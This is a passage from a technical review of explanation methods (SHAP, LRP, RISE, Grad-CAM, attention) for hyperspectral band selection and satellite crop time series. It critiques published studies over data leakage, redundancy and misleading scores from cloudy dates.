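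Other bands hold mostly noise. Water vapour absorbs nearly all light around 1,400 and 1,900 nanometres, and data providers usually delete the bands there. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) lists the deleted Salinas bands as 108 to 112, 154 to 167 and 224. Deleting bands changes the numbers of those that follow. If we spread the original 224 bands evenly from 400 to 2,500 nanometres, band 160 lies at 1,897 nanometres, where water vapour absorbs nearly all light. But band 160 of the shortened file is band 179 of the original, at about 2,076 nanometres. Plotting scores against the shortened file's band numbers can therefore lead readers to the wrong physical explanation.

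The inputs are also small. Researchers often have labels for individual pixels in one scene, so they cut a square patch around each labelled pixel and train the network to predict the class of the centre pixel. A patch of 13 by 13 pixels from Pavia University is only 17 metres wide. Patches around neighbouring pixels overlap, so if some are used for training and others for testing, the two sets share pixels.

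### Why principal components hide the wavelengths

Many pipelines first compress the bands with principal component analysis (PCA). It replaces them with a few weighted sums, called components, chosen to keep as much of the variation as possible. Alkhatib (2026), in *Data Leakage in Patch-Based Hyperspectral Image Classification*, reduces the 103 bands of Pavia University to 15 components this way. If $x$ is a pixel's spectrum, $\mu$ the mean spectrum and $W$ the matrix of weights, the network receives

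$$z=W^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

SHAP or LRP applied to this network scores the components. Each component mixes all the bands, so its score doesn't correspond to any single wavelength.

Because PCA is linear, a user can carry gradient-based scores back to the bands, but the resulting band scores partly reflect the compression. For example, if two bands have equal weights of 0.707 in one component, and a pixel exceeds the mean by 0.20 in one band and 0.15 in the other, the component equals 0.25. If the network multiplies it by 10, the output is 2.5, and the bands score 1.4 and 1.1. The network received only the bands' weighted sum, so it could not weight one band more than the other. PCA may also discard a narrow absorption feature that varies little across the scene, and no explanation can recover it.

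To explain a model trained on PCA components, a user can alter the original bands, apply the same PCA to the altered spectrum and then run the network. Attribution through an encoder works the same way, and the scores describe the whole pipeline. Training on the original bands removes the need for this step but takes more computation.

### Scoring each band as a whole

In *Explainability-Driven Dimensionality Reduction for Hyperspectral Imaging*, Haidar and Oramas (2025) kept all the bands and adapted three methods to give each band one score per patch.

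For SHAP, they drew 30 random subsets $S_t$ of bands for each band $b$ and ran the network with and without that band:

$$\phi_b\approx\frac{1}{30}\sum_{t=1}^{30}\big[f_c(x_{S_t\cup\{b\}})-f_c(x_{S_t})\big]$$

Sampling 30 subsets per band takes 6,180 model runs per patch for Pavia University and 12,240 for Salinas. Thirty subsets is a small sample when bands are redundant. In the ten-band example, a band changes the score only if it is added before the other nine, which happens in a tenth of all orders. Thirty samples include about three such cases, and the estimate is 0.2 with a typical error of 0.11.

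The size of the subsets matters too, because Shapley values require every size to be equally likely. Haidar and Oramas don't specify how they chose the sizes. If each band instead joined a subset with probability one half, the other nine would all be missing in only one subset out of 512, and 30 samples would give a score of exactly 0 in 94 per cent of cases. Averaging over thousands of patches reduces the random error but can't correct a wrong choice of subset sizes.

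For RISE, they generated 5,000 random masks that each hide half of the bands across the whole patch. A band's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible. The cost doesn't depend on the number of bands, but redundancy makes the scores almost equal:

| Method | Score of each of the ten useful bands | Score of a band the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one band at a time | 0 | 0 |
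| Exact Shapley values | 0.2 | 0 |
| RISE, single bands | 3.000 | 2.998 |
| RISE, the ten bands masked together | 3 | 2 |

LRP needs no masks. Haidar and Oramas started from the logit of the true class and used a different propagation rule for each part of the network, including one that favours positive contributions in the early layers. LRP gives a score $r_{jkb}$ to every band at every position, and they added up the positive ones:

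$$O_b=\sum_{j,k}\max(0,\,r_{jkb})$$

Dropping negative scores stops a band's contributions from cancelling across the patch, but a band with $+0.5$ at one pixel and $-0.5$ at another then ranks as high as a band with $+0.5$ alone.

Grouping neighbouring bands deals with redundancy directly, as the last row of the table shows. Blocks of ten bands turn Pavia University into 11 players, which have only 2,048 coalitions, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. Salinas would need blocks of about 20 bands to have the same number of coalitions. Fixed blocks can split an absorption feature in two, so boundaries that follow known spectral regions are easier to interpret. Grouping also reduces spectral resolution, since a score for a block 200 nanometres wide can't show which narrow feature inside it mattered.

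### Three-dimensional Grad-CAM

Some hyperspectral networks slide their filters along the spectrum as well as across the image. Their feature maps then keep a spectral position $d$ next to the row and column. De Lucia, Lapegna and Romano (2022), in *Towards explainable AI for hyperspectral image classification in Edge Computing environments*, extended Grad-CAM to such networks. The method averages the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a three-dimensional map and then combines the maps as usual:

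$$w_p=\frac1Z\sum_{j,k,d}\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A^p_{jkd}},\qquad L^c_{jkd}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_p w_pA^p_{jkd}\Big)$$

Software enlarges the resulting volume of scores to the size of the input, giving one value for each band at each pixel.

The enlargement hides how coarse the spectral detail is. If three layers each halve the length of the spectrum, 103 bands shrink to about 13 positions, each covering roughly 33 nanometres. Interpolation produces a smooth curve over 103 bands from those 13 values. The method also fails on layers that no longer have a spectral axis. Some hybrid networks apply three-dimensional filters and then merge the spectral positions into ordinary channels, so the user has to take the maps from the last layer before the merge.

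De Lucia and colleagues also used a spectral-cumulative version. *Beyond 2D and More* (Turan, 2023), a master's thesis on explaining hyperspectral classifiers, describes it as a single value per pixel for the activation over all bands. That makes the map easy to draw but removes the band scores that justified the extra dimension. De Lucia and colleagues report that an observer can interpret the network's choices by looking at the activation volumes, which supports the method's readability but not its faithfulness.

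### Guided backpropagation and nearly uniform scores

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient for every band at every pixel, with one change. At each ReLU, it passes a signal back only where both the neuron's activation and the incoming signal are positive:

$$R^{l}=(A^{l}>0)\,(R^{l+1}>0)\,R^{l+1}$$

Turan applied it to a convolutional network that classified 23-by-23-pixel patches from Pavia University, and computed the mean, lowest and highest value of each band for each class. For most classes, the mean was roughly level across much of the spectrum. Trees, metal sheets and bricks had stable means but wide ranges. Bitumen had raised values between bands 10 and 25.

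The exceptions were narrow spikes, which appeared somewhere between bands 70 and 85 for asphalt, meadows, gravel, bare soil and shadows. Materials this different are unlikely to share one distinctive absorption feature, so the spikes may come from the sensor or from the network's weights. Replacing those bands and measuring the change in the output would test whether the network relies on them.

The scores are probably flat partly because many bands are similar, so a network can spread its weights over them. The method may also flatten the scores, because it sums signals from every first-layer filter for each band, which evens out differences. Haidar and Oramas treat the uniform scores as a reason to look for sharper attributions, but a flat curve may be faithful to the network, in which case a method that always produces peaks would explain it less well.

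Turan also compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on patches from 7 to 23 pixels wide. For most classes, the Grad-CAM++ heatmaps were concentrated near the centre, as expected when the label belongs to the centre pixel. With 11-pixel patches, Grad-CAM gave no map for gravel and shadows. Turan attributes this to class imbalance, the patch size and the complexity of the model. A simpler possibility is that the weighted sum of the feature maps was negative everywhere, so the final ReLU set the whole map to zero.

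### Retraining networks on 30 selected bands

Haidar and Oramas used their band scores to choose a smaller set of bands. They worked with Tri-CNN, which has separate branches for spectral, spatial and combined features, and HSI-CNN, which rearranges spectra into two-dimensional matrices. Tri-CNN received 13 by 13 pixel patches from Pavia University and 11 by 11 patches from Salinas, while HSI-CNN received 3 by 3 patches.

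For each patch, they ranked the bands and replaced them with the training mean, a fifth of the bands at a time. They also started from zeros and restored the bands in the same order. They gave the highest influence scores to the bands whose removal or return changed the confidence most. Each step changes about 21 bands at once for Pavia University and 41 for Salinas, so the test can't separate their effects within one patch.

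They then retrained each network five times on the 30 most influential bands. The table gives the average test accuracy in per cent.

| Network and scene | All bands | 30 from LRP | 30 from SHAP | 30 from RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-CNN, Pavia University | 91.94 | 91.68 | 91.47 | 91.21 |
| Tri-CNN, Salinas | 99.85 | 99.82 | 99.86 | 99.86 |
| HSI-CNN, Pavia University | 95.25 | 92.92 | 92.98 | 92.94 |
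| HSI-CNN, Salinas | 97.30 | 94.89 | 94.75 | 95.94 |

Haidar and Oramas conclude that as few as 30 bands match or exceed the full spectrum. This is roughly true of Tri-CNN, which lost at most 0.73 points of accuracy. HSI-CNN lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points in all six comparisons, and its error rate on Pavia University rose from 4.8 to 7.1 per cent. The selected bands exceeded the full spectrum in two of the 12 comparisons, by 0.01 points each.

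The quality of the explanations hardly affected the accuracy of networks retrained on the selected bands. Haidar and Oramas measured explanation quality by multiplying each patch by its scores and recording how much confidence the network lost, so a smaller loss is better. For Tri-CNN on Salinas, the loss was 26.6 per cent with LRP, 15.0 with RISE and 7.1 with SHAP, but the networks retrained on the three selections were all 99.8 to 99.9 per cent accurate. Either the confidence measure does not reflect which bands matter, or almost any broad selection of 30 bands is good enough for this scene.

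A random control would help decide between these, but Haidar and Oramas didn't include one. Thirty bands spaced evenly across Pavia University's spectral range would be about 14 nanometres apart, closer together than Sentinel-2's red-edge bands, so they might do just as well. As *Illusion of Explainability* found for crop mapping, a plausible and faithful ranking does not necessarily identify the bands that help a retrained model.

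Agreement between the methods is also weak evidence here. Haidar and Oramas report that all three selected bands mainly between 430 and 840 nanometres for Pavia University, but that interval covers 95 per cent of the sensor's range. The peaks inside it differed, and for Tri-CNN they were at 550 nanometres for LRP, 730 for SHAP and 700 for RISE.

### Overlap between training and test patches

Two patches that extend $r$ pixels from their centres overlap if the centres are at most $2r$ pixels apart in both rows and columns. Patches of 13 by 13 pixels have $r=6$, so their centres must be at least 13 pixels apart in rows or columns to avoid overlap.

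Haidar and Oramas cut dense, overlapping patches and do not report separating the training and test areas spatially. For Tri-CNN on Salinas, they trained on 75 per cent of the patches. If they drew these at random, the chance that a test pixel inside a field has no training pixels among its eight neighbours is 1 in 65,536. They also chose the bands on one half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other half. If they made that split at random too, they chose the bands using pixels right next to the ones on which they measured accuracy.

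Alkhatib, who also led the design of Tri-CNN, measured the effect of such overlap on the Pavia University scene. With 94 random training pixels per class and 13 by 13 patches, training patches of the same class covered 61 per cent of the test-patch pixels. Alkhatib then trained six models on 9 by 9 patches, using both random and spatially separated samples. With separated samples, the accuracy of a three-dimensional convolutional network fell from 96.2 to 55.2 per cent, and that of a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, fell from 62.2 to 51.3 per cent. The network's lead shrank from 34.0 to 3.9 percentage points.

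Faghih and colleagues found smaller but consistent losses on Salinas, where they gave ten models the same tuning budget. Macro-F1, which combines missed pixels and false alarms and weights all classes equally, fell by 0.147 on average when they separated the training and test areas, and the ranking of the models changed by up to five places. All ten models misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in all five runs. Faghih and colleagues attribute these shared errors to classes with ambiguous spectra. If so, the bands lack the information needed to classify those pixels, and no band ranking could reveal it.

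High accuracy after band selection is therefore hard to interpret. *DBXAI*, a preprint, used DeepLIFT, LRP and GradientSHAP to select 14 bands of Indian Pines, another airborne scene of farmland. With those bands, the accuracy of a network called SSRN fell only from 99.8 to 98.0 per cent. But Dabo, Linardi and Paris (2026), in *Rethinking HyperSpectral Image Classification (HSIC) Benchmark with Explainability (xAI)*, found that SSRN with all bands of the same scene scored 100 per cent when training and test pixels were sampled at random and 65 per cent when they came from separate areas. If the preprint used random sampling, its comparison can't show whether the 14 bands would work in a new place.

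Dabo and colleagues also tested whether overlap changes the explanations. They set the centre pixel of each patch to zero and measured the drop in the probability of the true class. The drop was close to zero with random sampling and consistently positive with separated areas. Integrated Gradients maps, averaged over test patches, were diffuse with random sampling and mostly concentrated near the centre with separated areas. They conclude that overlap encourages networks to rely on the surroundings as a shortcut.

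The maps fit that conclusion, but the probability test is less convincing. A network that is right almost every time probably outputs probabilities near 1, which can hide the effect. Using the surrounding pixels isn't always a mistake either, because they usually belong to the same field as the centre pixel. Dabo and colleagues averaged the maps over the bands, so their results don't show whether overlap also changes band rankings.

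### The winning HYPERVIEW soil model

HYPERVIEW was a competition to estimate phosphorus, potassium, magnesium and acidity in soil from airborne images with 150 bands between 462 and 942 nanometres. The winning model, EAGLEEYES, uses a random forest for each of the four quantities. Its inputs are 1,200 features computed from the bands, such as spectral gradients, which measure how reflectance changes from one wavelength to the next. *Red Teaming Models for Hyperspectral Image Analysis Using Explainable AI* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) uses SHAP to look for weaknesses in EAGLEEYES. EAGLEEYES inspired the model on board the INTUITION-1 satellite, so the paper also examines a version for that satellite's 192 bands.

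A list of 1,200 scores is hard to read, so they used the additivity of Shapley values. For any group $G$ of features, the group's score for one image is

$$\phi_G(x)=\sum_{i\in G}\phi_i(x)$$

They grouped the features separately by wavelength and by transformation, and also drew a chart with both. The important features were spread over many wavelengths. Grouping by transformation was more informative because spectral gradients dominated and most other transformations had little effect. The wavelength of a gradient feature is only approximate, since the feature depends on at least two bands.

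Plots of the model's predictions had already shown that 90 per cent fell within a narrow range, with large errors for unusual soils. The SHAP scores suggested that this was because less than 1 per cent of the features had most of the influence on the predictions. For phosphorus, the effect of the leading feature rose until the feature reached about 2 and then levelled off, so the model didn't distinguish between values above that. A less important feature mattered mainly for a few outliers, which Zaigrajew and colleagues interpret as memorization. The scores didn't help with individual errors, because the same features were important in overestimates, underestimates and good predictions.

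Zaigrajew and colleagues then retrained the model on the few features with the highest SHAP scores. The table gives the mean absolute error (lower is better) for the 150-band version.

| Features | Phosphorus | Potassium | Magnesium | Acidity (pH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,200 | 22.6 | 48.4 | 31.3 | 0.206 |
| Best 3 | 23.3 | 48.7 | 32.6 | 0.213 |

The error rose by 1 to 4 per cent. In the 192-band version, using only three of the 1,490 features gave errors up to 5 per cent higher. Versions with spatial features needed five or six features for a similar result.

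The small loss shows that the full model gained little from the other 1,197 features, but not that these three are the right ones for measuring soil. The comparison includes neither a model with three random features nor a constant prediction for every field. The constant prediction matters because the full model's predictions stayed within a narrow range. If always predicting the average gave an error near 23 for phosphorus, the full and three-feature models would not have learned much from the spectrum.

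### Hyperspectral data from satellites

Satellites with hundreds of bands have much larger pixels than the airborne sensors. The German EnMAP satellite records 224 bands between 420 and 2,450 nanometres in 30-metre pixels, so a patch of 5 by 5 pixels is 150 metres wide. *Dual-Stream 2D and 3D-SE-ResNet Architectures for Crop Mapping* (2026) reports a test on 106 fields of a large Hungarian estate. The researchers kept each field entirely in the training set or the test set, which avoids the worst of the overlap problem, and trained each model 25 times. Their single-date network was 97.2 per cent accurate in November and 99.2 per cent in March.

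The researchers reported importance for five spectral regions instead of 219 separate bands. In November, when young crops left much of the soil visible, the region from 1,480 to 1,760 nanometres had 30.1 per cent of the importance and the region from 1,950 to 2,450 had 10.9. In March, visible light had 34.6 per cent and near-infrared 26.1. The researchers link the change to a shift from soil to green leaves. Because the regions differ in width, their shares should be compared with an even spread over wavelengths, which would give the 1,480 to 1,760 region about 15 per cent and the 1,950 to 2,450 region about 27. The importance in November was therefore concentrated around 1,600 nanometres, not in short-wave infrared light generally.

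*Hyperspectral assessment of wheat lodging from field to EnMAP* compares model explanations across two instruments. The best model explained 66 per cent of the variation in lodging (fallen stalks) with field spectra and 60 per cent with EnMAP satellite data. SHAP and three other measures of band relevance consistently highlighted six spectral regions, around 550, 670, 720 to 740, 865, 1,650 and 2,130 to 2,190 nanometres. Reporting regions rather than single bands makes sense when neighbouring bands are interchangeable. But because all the measures describe models of the same correlated spectra, their agreement doesn't show that each region is necessary.

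Explanations can also guide the design of a model. In *Optimizing deep learning for satellite hyperspectral data*, Linardi, Dabo and Paris (2025) took two networks built for airborne images and adapted them to map crops with the Italian PRISMA satellite. They trained several copies of each network with different settings and compared the copies' Integrated Gradients explanations. The settings with the most consistent explanations also gave the best macro-F1 on the test set. Checking consistency takes little work and needs no labels for the explanations, but it can miss a shortcut that all the copies learned from the same fields.

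## Scoring dates in satellite image time series

In the Hungarian crop study, the important wavelengths changed between November and March. A model that receives images from the whole season can also use how a field changes over time, which helps it distinguish crops that look alike on any single day. It may identify winter barley because a field was green in May and brown by early July, and neither a heatmap nor a band ranking can show that. Some explanations discard the dates at the last step. For example, *Illusion of Explainability* sums GradientSHAP scores over dates to get one score per band.

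Satellite series are irregular. A field gets more images where neighbouring Sentinel-2 tracks overlap, so fields in one Bavarian dataset have between 70 and 144 images for 2018. Clouds also hide the ground on different days in different places. Clear images taken a few days apart are nearly identical, so dates are redundant in the same way as adjoining hyperspectral bands. Hiding the 10 May image may not change the prediction if the model still has the one from 12 May.

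### Single dates, windows and growth stages

A single pixel with 40 dates and 10 bands has 400 input values. Computing exact Shapley values is infeasible when each input is a separate player, so users group dates, bands or both. The table assumes a season from March to October with six growth stages.

| Players | Number | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Each band on each date | 400 | about $10^{120}$ |
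| Each date | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| Four band groups in each growth stage | 24 | 17 million |
| Each month | 8 | 256 |
| Each growth stage | 6 | 64 |

*MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark on recordings of human movement, compares the same kinds of player: time windows, body joints, and each joint in each window. With four windows and 17 joints, the last kind gives 68 players. In a satellite series, bands or places would replace the joints.

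Windows of equal length can cut an event such as harvest in two. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) tests equal windows and seven algorithms that look for natural boundaries in the data. With its default settings, one of these algorithms found only a single segment, and a single player that spans the whole series gives no information about which dates matter. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) finds separate segments for each group of variables, while still assigning each value to exactly one player. For crops, it might place a boundary at green-up for the visible bands and at harvest for the short-wave infrared bands.

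Growth stages are the easiest players to interpret, but fields reach them on different days, so the user needs stage dates for every field. In *Explainability of Sub-Field Level Crop Yield Prediction using Remote Sensing*, Najjar, Miranda and colleagues (2024) scored single dates and then added up the scores within each stage. Adding favours long stages. If maturity has eight dates scoring 0.05 each and flowering has two scoring 0.15 each, maturity ranks higher by sum (0.40 to 0.30), but flowering ranks higher by average (0.15 to 0.05). The team also found that the most important stages changed with how they sampled the images over time, so a ranking of stages depends partly on which dates the model received.

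### Deleting a date or filling it

As with image patches, a user can delete a date from a transformer's input instead of filling it. This is only safe if the model receives the calendar date of each image. If it receives the image's position in the sequence instead, deleting the 20th image moves every later image up one position, and the score for the deleted date includes the effect of that shift.

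If a network needs a fixed number of dates, each removed date must be filled with substitute values. The average over the whole archive is a poor choice because it mixes seasons. If a field has an NDVI of 0.75 in June and the yearly average is 0.45, this fill makes a healthy crop seem to lose much of its foliage for a few days and then recover. Using the average of other fields on the same date avoids this. Interpolating between neighbouring dates looks even more natural, but it restores most of the information the method removed. With an NDVI of 0.60 on 5 May and 0.70 on 15 May, the interpolated value for 10 May is 0.65, and that date will score close to zero unless something sudden, such as mowing, happened around then.

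Some inputs have no sensible average. The yield model that Najjar and colleagues explained in their 2025 study of multimodal networks also receives a code for each pixel's scene class (cloud, shadow, vegetation and so on), with a 1 for the class that applies and 0 for the rest. Their Shapley sampling replaces a whole date with the mean of each variable, which turns the code into a mixture that no real image has, such as 0.2 cloud and 0.5 vegetation.

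Training can prepare a model for missing dates. *TimeSenCLIP* (2025) trains a vision-language model for satellite series, randomly hiding a run of consecutive dates in some batches and collapsing the series into its median in others. Deleting a season is less likely to give such a model an out-of-distribution input.

### Key dates from attention weights

A transformer already computes weights between dates, and these are a tempting substitute for attribution scores. Its attention matrix $A$ has one row and one column per date. The entry $A_{ij}$ is the weight of date $j$ in the new representation of date $i$, and each row sums to 1. To get the importance of date $d$ for one field, Obadic, Roscher and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Self-Attention for Crop-type Classification Explainability*, average its column over the field's $T$ dates:

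$$\alpha_d=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}A_{id}$$

With three dates, April, May and July, the rows might be (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.0, 0.8, 0.2). The column averages are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so May is the key date. Averaging $\alpha_d$ over all fields of one crop gives that crop's profile, and averaging over all test fields gives the key dates for the whole task.

Obadic and colleagues applied this to 75,683 Bavarian fields with 12 crop types. The input for each field was a time series of 13 band values, averaged over the field's pixels. The original version of the model drew 70 random images per field and numbered them in order, so the same position could correspond to different dates in different fields. They instead kept all the images and encoded their acquisition dates, with no loss of accuracy. Their model had one attention layer with one head, so there was only one attention matrix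 to interpret.

The model's attention was highest on 1 July, 3 July and 7 May, when one crop looked different from the others. In early July, winter barley had a lower average NDVI than the other crops, and an example barley field had turned from green in May to brown, which the team reads as harvest. On 7 May, maize was the only crop whose average NDVI indicated sparse vegetation, because it had barely started to grow. The model put little weight on the green barley field in May or on green maize in July.

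To test the ranking, the team trained new models on only the top-ranked dates. Three dates gave 86 per cent of the full model's average class accuracy, and 15 dates matched it. This is good evidence that the top dates carry a lot of information, but the team didn't compare them with randomly chosen dates. Three random clear days between May and July might have done nearly as well. Two of the top three dates are also only two days apart, so the second probably added little. Ranking by importance ignores this overlap, so someone choosing three images to buy would do better to spread them out.

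The team then removed one crop at a time from the data and retrained the model. Without grassland, the important dates for winter barley moved from July to late April and May. Obadic and colleagues conclude that attention highlights the events that separate the crops in the dataset, not every important event in a crop's life. This is reasonable, since a classifier only has to tell the classes apart. But some of the shift may be due to chance. Removing grassland, which made up 59 per cent of the fields, cut the data by more than half, so the rest of the training would differ even with the same random seed. Retraining on the complete data with another seed would show how much the profile changes by chance.

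### Whether attention measures importance

The main argument for attention is that the weights are part of the computation. They need no replacement values and no extra model runs, and a date with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum that forms the new representations:

$$h_i=\sum_{j}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The main objection to scoring dates by attention weight is that the weight is only part of a date's contribution. The contribution of date $j$ is its weight times the value vector $v_j$, which the network computes from that date's image. Suppose, for simplicity, that the values are single numbers. If June has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1, and May has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 0.9, then June contributes 0.06 and May 0.27, even though June has the larger weight. The weights are also never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a crop from evidence against it.

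A zero attention weight also does not prove that the model ignored a date, because a transformer layer has a residual connection that passes each date's own features on to the next step. Obadic and colleagues infer from their sparse matrices that the new representations consist only of the highly attended dates, which is true of $h_i$ but not of the layer's output after the residual connection.

Language model researchers debated this earlier. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that attention in recurrent networks correlated weakly with gradient-based importance, and that quite different attention weights could produce the same prediction. Others replied that this doesn't rule out attention as an explanation. *Is Sparse Attention More Interpretable?* (2021) found that forcing attention onto fewer inputs did not improve attention's results on some of the tests from that debate. This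 matters here because the Bavarian analysis assumes sparse attention.

Larger models are harder to interpret because they have several layers and several heads. After the first layer, each position mixes information from many dates, and the heads focus on different parts of the season. *An Inherently-Interpretable Approach to Uncover the Head Importance of Attention Networks* (Obadic, Rigon and Zhu, 2026) addresses the problem of multiple heads with a crop classifier that assigns a weight to each head as it computes a prediction. Obadic et al. report high accuracy and say that only the most significant heads need to be inspected.

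Najjar and colleagues provide the most direct later comparison, on maize fields in Argentina. They scored dates with attention rollout, a variant that also uses gradients (called generic attention), and Shapley sampling. They checked the scores for infidelity, which measures the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes when the input changes, and for sensitivity, which measures how much the scores change when the input is slightly disturbed. All three methods had low infidelity. Generic attention was clearly the most sensitive, and rollout was the most stable on maize and on most of the other crops.

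The team prefers rollout, with Shapley sampling a close second. These checks support that choice less than they seem to. If small disturbances barely change the predicted yield, almost any set of small scores will have low infidelity, and the team did not compare the methods against random scores. A method can also be stable without being faithful, since one that gave every pixel the same date scores would be perfectly stable. The team's other reasons are that rollout is much faster and that it comes from inside the model, but the second reason assumes that rollout is faithful, which the tests were meant to establish.

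They also compared pairs of pixels within 20 maize fields. Pixels with similar attention were no more likely to have similar predicted yields, with an average correlation of about zero. This doesn't show that attention is wrong, since a model could use the same three dates in every pixel and predict different yields because the crop looked different on those dates. Attention would then identify the dates correctly without showing what the model detected on them.

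### Class activation maps over time

Grad-CAM and its relatives can score dates in networks that convolve over time. Höhl and colleagues describe a version for regression, called regression activation mapping, that other researchers used to explain wheat yields predicted from vegetation indices and weather. If the network averages its feature maps $A^p_t$ over time and applies one weight $v_p$ to each, the prediction splits exactly into dates:

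$$f(x)=b+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_p v_pA^p_t$$

The inner sum divided by $T$ is the contribution of position $t$, in the units of the model's prediction, such as tonnes per hectare. But after three layers with filters five dates long, each position depends on 13 dates. With an image every five days, a peak at 10 June may come from any image between 11 May and 10 July.

In *Exact*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use activation maps, as Region-CAM does, to get draft masks from a classifier trained on tile-level labels. Drawing crop boundaries on 10-metre images is slow, so they train a segmentation model on these masks, called pseudo-labels. They found that ordinary activation maps spread beyond the right fields, partly because different crops look alike at some times of the year.

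Their network processes the dates first and then the positions. For each small patch of ground, the first stage receives one token per date and one per crop class, and the attention between the two gives a weight $\tilde A^k_t$ for date $t$ and crop $k$. The method uses these weights to combine the patch's date features $z_t$:

$$V^k=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde A^k_t\,z_t$$

It then compares $V^k$ between neighbouring patches and spreads activation between similar ones. Dates with little weight for a crop therefore have little effect on whether two neighbours are treated as similar. During training, an extra loss term moves the original map closer to this refined one. A further step produces the final masks by comparing each patch with typical examples of each crop.

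On PASTIS, a French collection of Sentinel-2 time series, the pseudo-labels reached a mean intersection over union of 75.6 per cent, against 69.5 for the plain activation maps. A segmentation model trained on the pseudo-labels scored 62.0 on the test set, against 65.4 when trained on hand-drawn masks.

These figures measure agreement with the true fields. They show that the network's features distinguish crops in the right places, so the classifier probably doesn't rely only on something common to the whole tile, such as haze on a certain day. They don't show that the maps are faithful to the classifier, because the final masks come from similarity to typical examples rather than from the weights that produce the classifier's output, and because the method blanks out every crop missing from the tile's true label.

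The date weights have been tested even less. Adding the temporal step alone raised the score of the pseudo-labels from 69.5 to 72.3, while using colour and brightness instead raised it only to 69.9. Equal weights on all dates might have given some of the same gain, though the weights may well pick out useful dates. A direct test would delete the highest-weighted dates for a crop and measure the drop in its logit.

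### Checks in recent yield studies

Most recent yield studies check their date scores against agronomy. In *T-MoXAI* (2026), Shapley values for one high-yield prediction were largest on day 0 and day 28, which the paper links to early establishment and mid-season growth. *Attention-based Multi-modal Deep Learning Model of Spatio-temporal Crop Yield Prediction* (2026) supports its attention maps by noting that the highest-scoring months fall within flowering and grain filling. *FARM* (2025), a canola model, reads monthly importance from the attention in layers 8 and 16, where each position already combines information from several months.

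Such matches are easy to get. If flowering and grain filling take up 60 days of a 150-day season, a randomly chosen date falls in them 40 per cent of the time, and almost any other date falls in some growth stage that could explain a high score. A match would be stronger evidence if researchers wrote down the expected stages before computing the scores.

Najjar and colleagues also reported mismatches. They had approximate growth-stage dates for some soybean fields and examined three in detail. The satellite scores were low while the leaves developed and higher from blooming onwards, peaking in two fields as the seeds filled. The weather scores were high at emergence and near harvest but low from podding to seed filling, when stress reduces yield most. They see this as a possible gap in the model.

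They also asked whether particular weather explains high scores, using a small decision tree to predict each day's score. For one farm in one season, the tree used only the number of days before harvest and reached an $R^2$ of 0.75 on both training and test data. The test is much weaker than it looks from its 88,000 rows. These come from 400 pixels in two fields, and all the pixels in a field share the same weather and scores, so only about 440 rows are distinct. Nearly all of those appear in both the training and the test data. In a single season on a single farm, the date also practically determines the weather, so the tree couldn't separate their effects.

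Yield depends heavily on the year, so date scores may reflect the years in the training data instead of the crop. In their main experiments, Najjar and colleagues trained and tested on different fields from the same years. When they held out a whole year for testing, the $R^2$ for field averages was negative in four of six years, meaning the model did worse than predicting the mean. *An Input-Frugal Deep Learning Framework for Weather-Driven National Crop-Yield Forecasting* (2026) uses a stricter design for its SHAP analysis, training on 18 seasons of Brazilian soybean data and keeping the last two for testing, although its inputs are weather records, not images.

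Removing dates tests their scores more directly than comparing the scores with agronomic knowledge. *Data-Centric Machine Learning for Earth Observation* (2024) deletes time steps in order of their scores, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important. The first order shows which periods the model needs, and the second shows which are enough on their own. For an air-pollution task, the hourly readings from the last two days were enough for a high $R^2$.

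### How cloudy dates can pass for seasonal insight

Clouds are bright in nearly every band and hide the crop underneath. In *Self-attention for raw optical Satellite Time Series Classification*, Rußwurm and Körner (2019) trained several networks on unfiltered Sentinel-2 series and computed the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the input at each date. In their two examples, a maize field and a summer barley field, a recurrent network and a transformer had non-zero gradients on only a few dates, all of them clear. Two convolutional networks responded to some cloudy dates. One of them, MS-ResNet, could suppress a run of three cloudy images but not an isolated one, and it also responded to winter images, when neither crop was in the field. The convolutional networks were also less accurate, at 87 and 83 per cent on 12 land-cover classes, compared with 90 for the recurrent network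 and 89 for the transformer.

MS-ResNet probably produces these scores because it can't fully filter out irrelevant images. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude instead that winter soil or an event in a particular week helps to identify maize.

Even if a model ignores cloudy dates, an explanation method that fills in removed dates can produce misleading scores. For example, a model that averages NDVI over the dates it recognises as clear outputs 0.8 for a field with one cloudy date and three clear dates at 0.8. If the method replaces the cloudy date with a clear pixel whose NDVI is 0.4, the model includes that value and its output falls to 0.7. The cloudy date then appears to have raised the output by 0.1, although the model ignored it.

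| Method | Score of the cloudy date | Score of each clear date |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | above 0 |
| Deleting the date | 0 | 0 |
| Filling the date | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Filling the cloudy date adds a false clear observation, which lowers the output to 0.7. The cloudy date therefore scores three quarters as high as a clear one, although the model never used it. Deleting dates instead scores the cloudy date correctly, but gives the clear dates zero because they are redundant. For a model trained on unfiltered series, a cloudy spectrum may be a better fill than an average one, because missing observations usually appear as clouds in its training data. Nobody seems to have tested this on satellite series.

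Averaging over fields creates another false pattern. Suppose two dates in May each add 0.3 to the output for rapeseed, but only when the sky is clear. If 80 per cent of the fields were clear on the first date and 20 per cent on the second, the average scores are 0.24 and 0.06. The profile then peaks at the first date because of the weather, not the crop. Averaging each date's scores over only the fields that were clear that day removes the peak.

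The hardest case is a model that uses clouds to identify a crop. If a weather front covered one district on 12 May, and that district grows most of the rapeseed in the dataset, bright pixels on that date are evidence for rapeseed in that dataset. A faithful method will therefore rank 12 May highest. Because rapeseed often flowers in mid-May, the score would look agronomically plausible even though the model would fail the following year.

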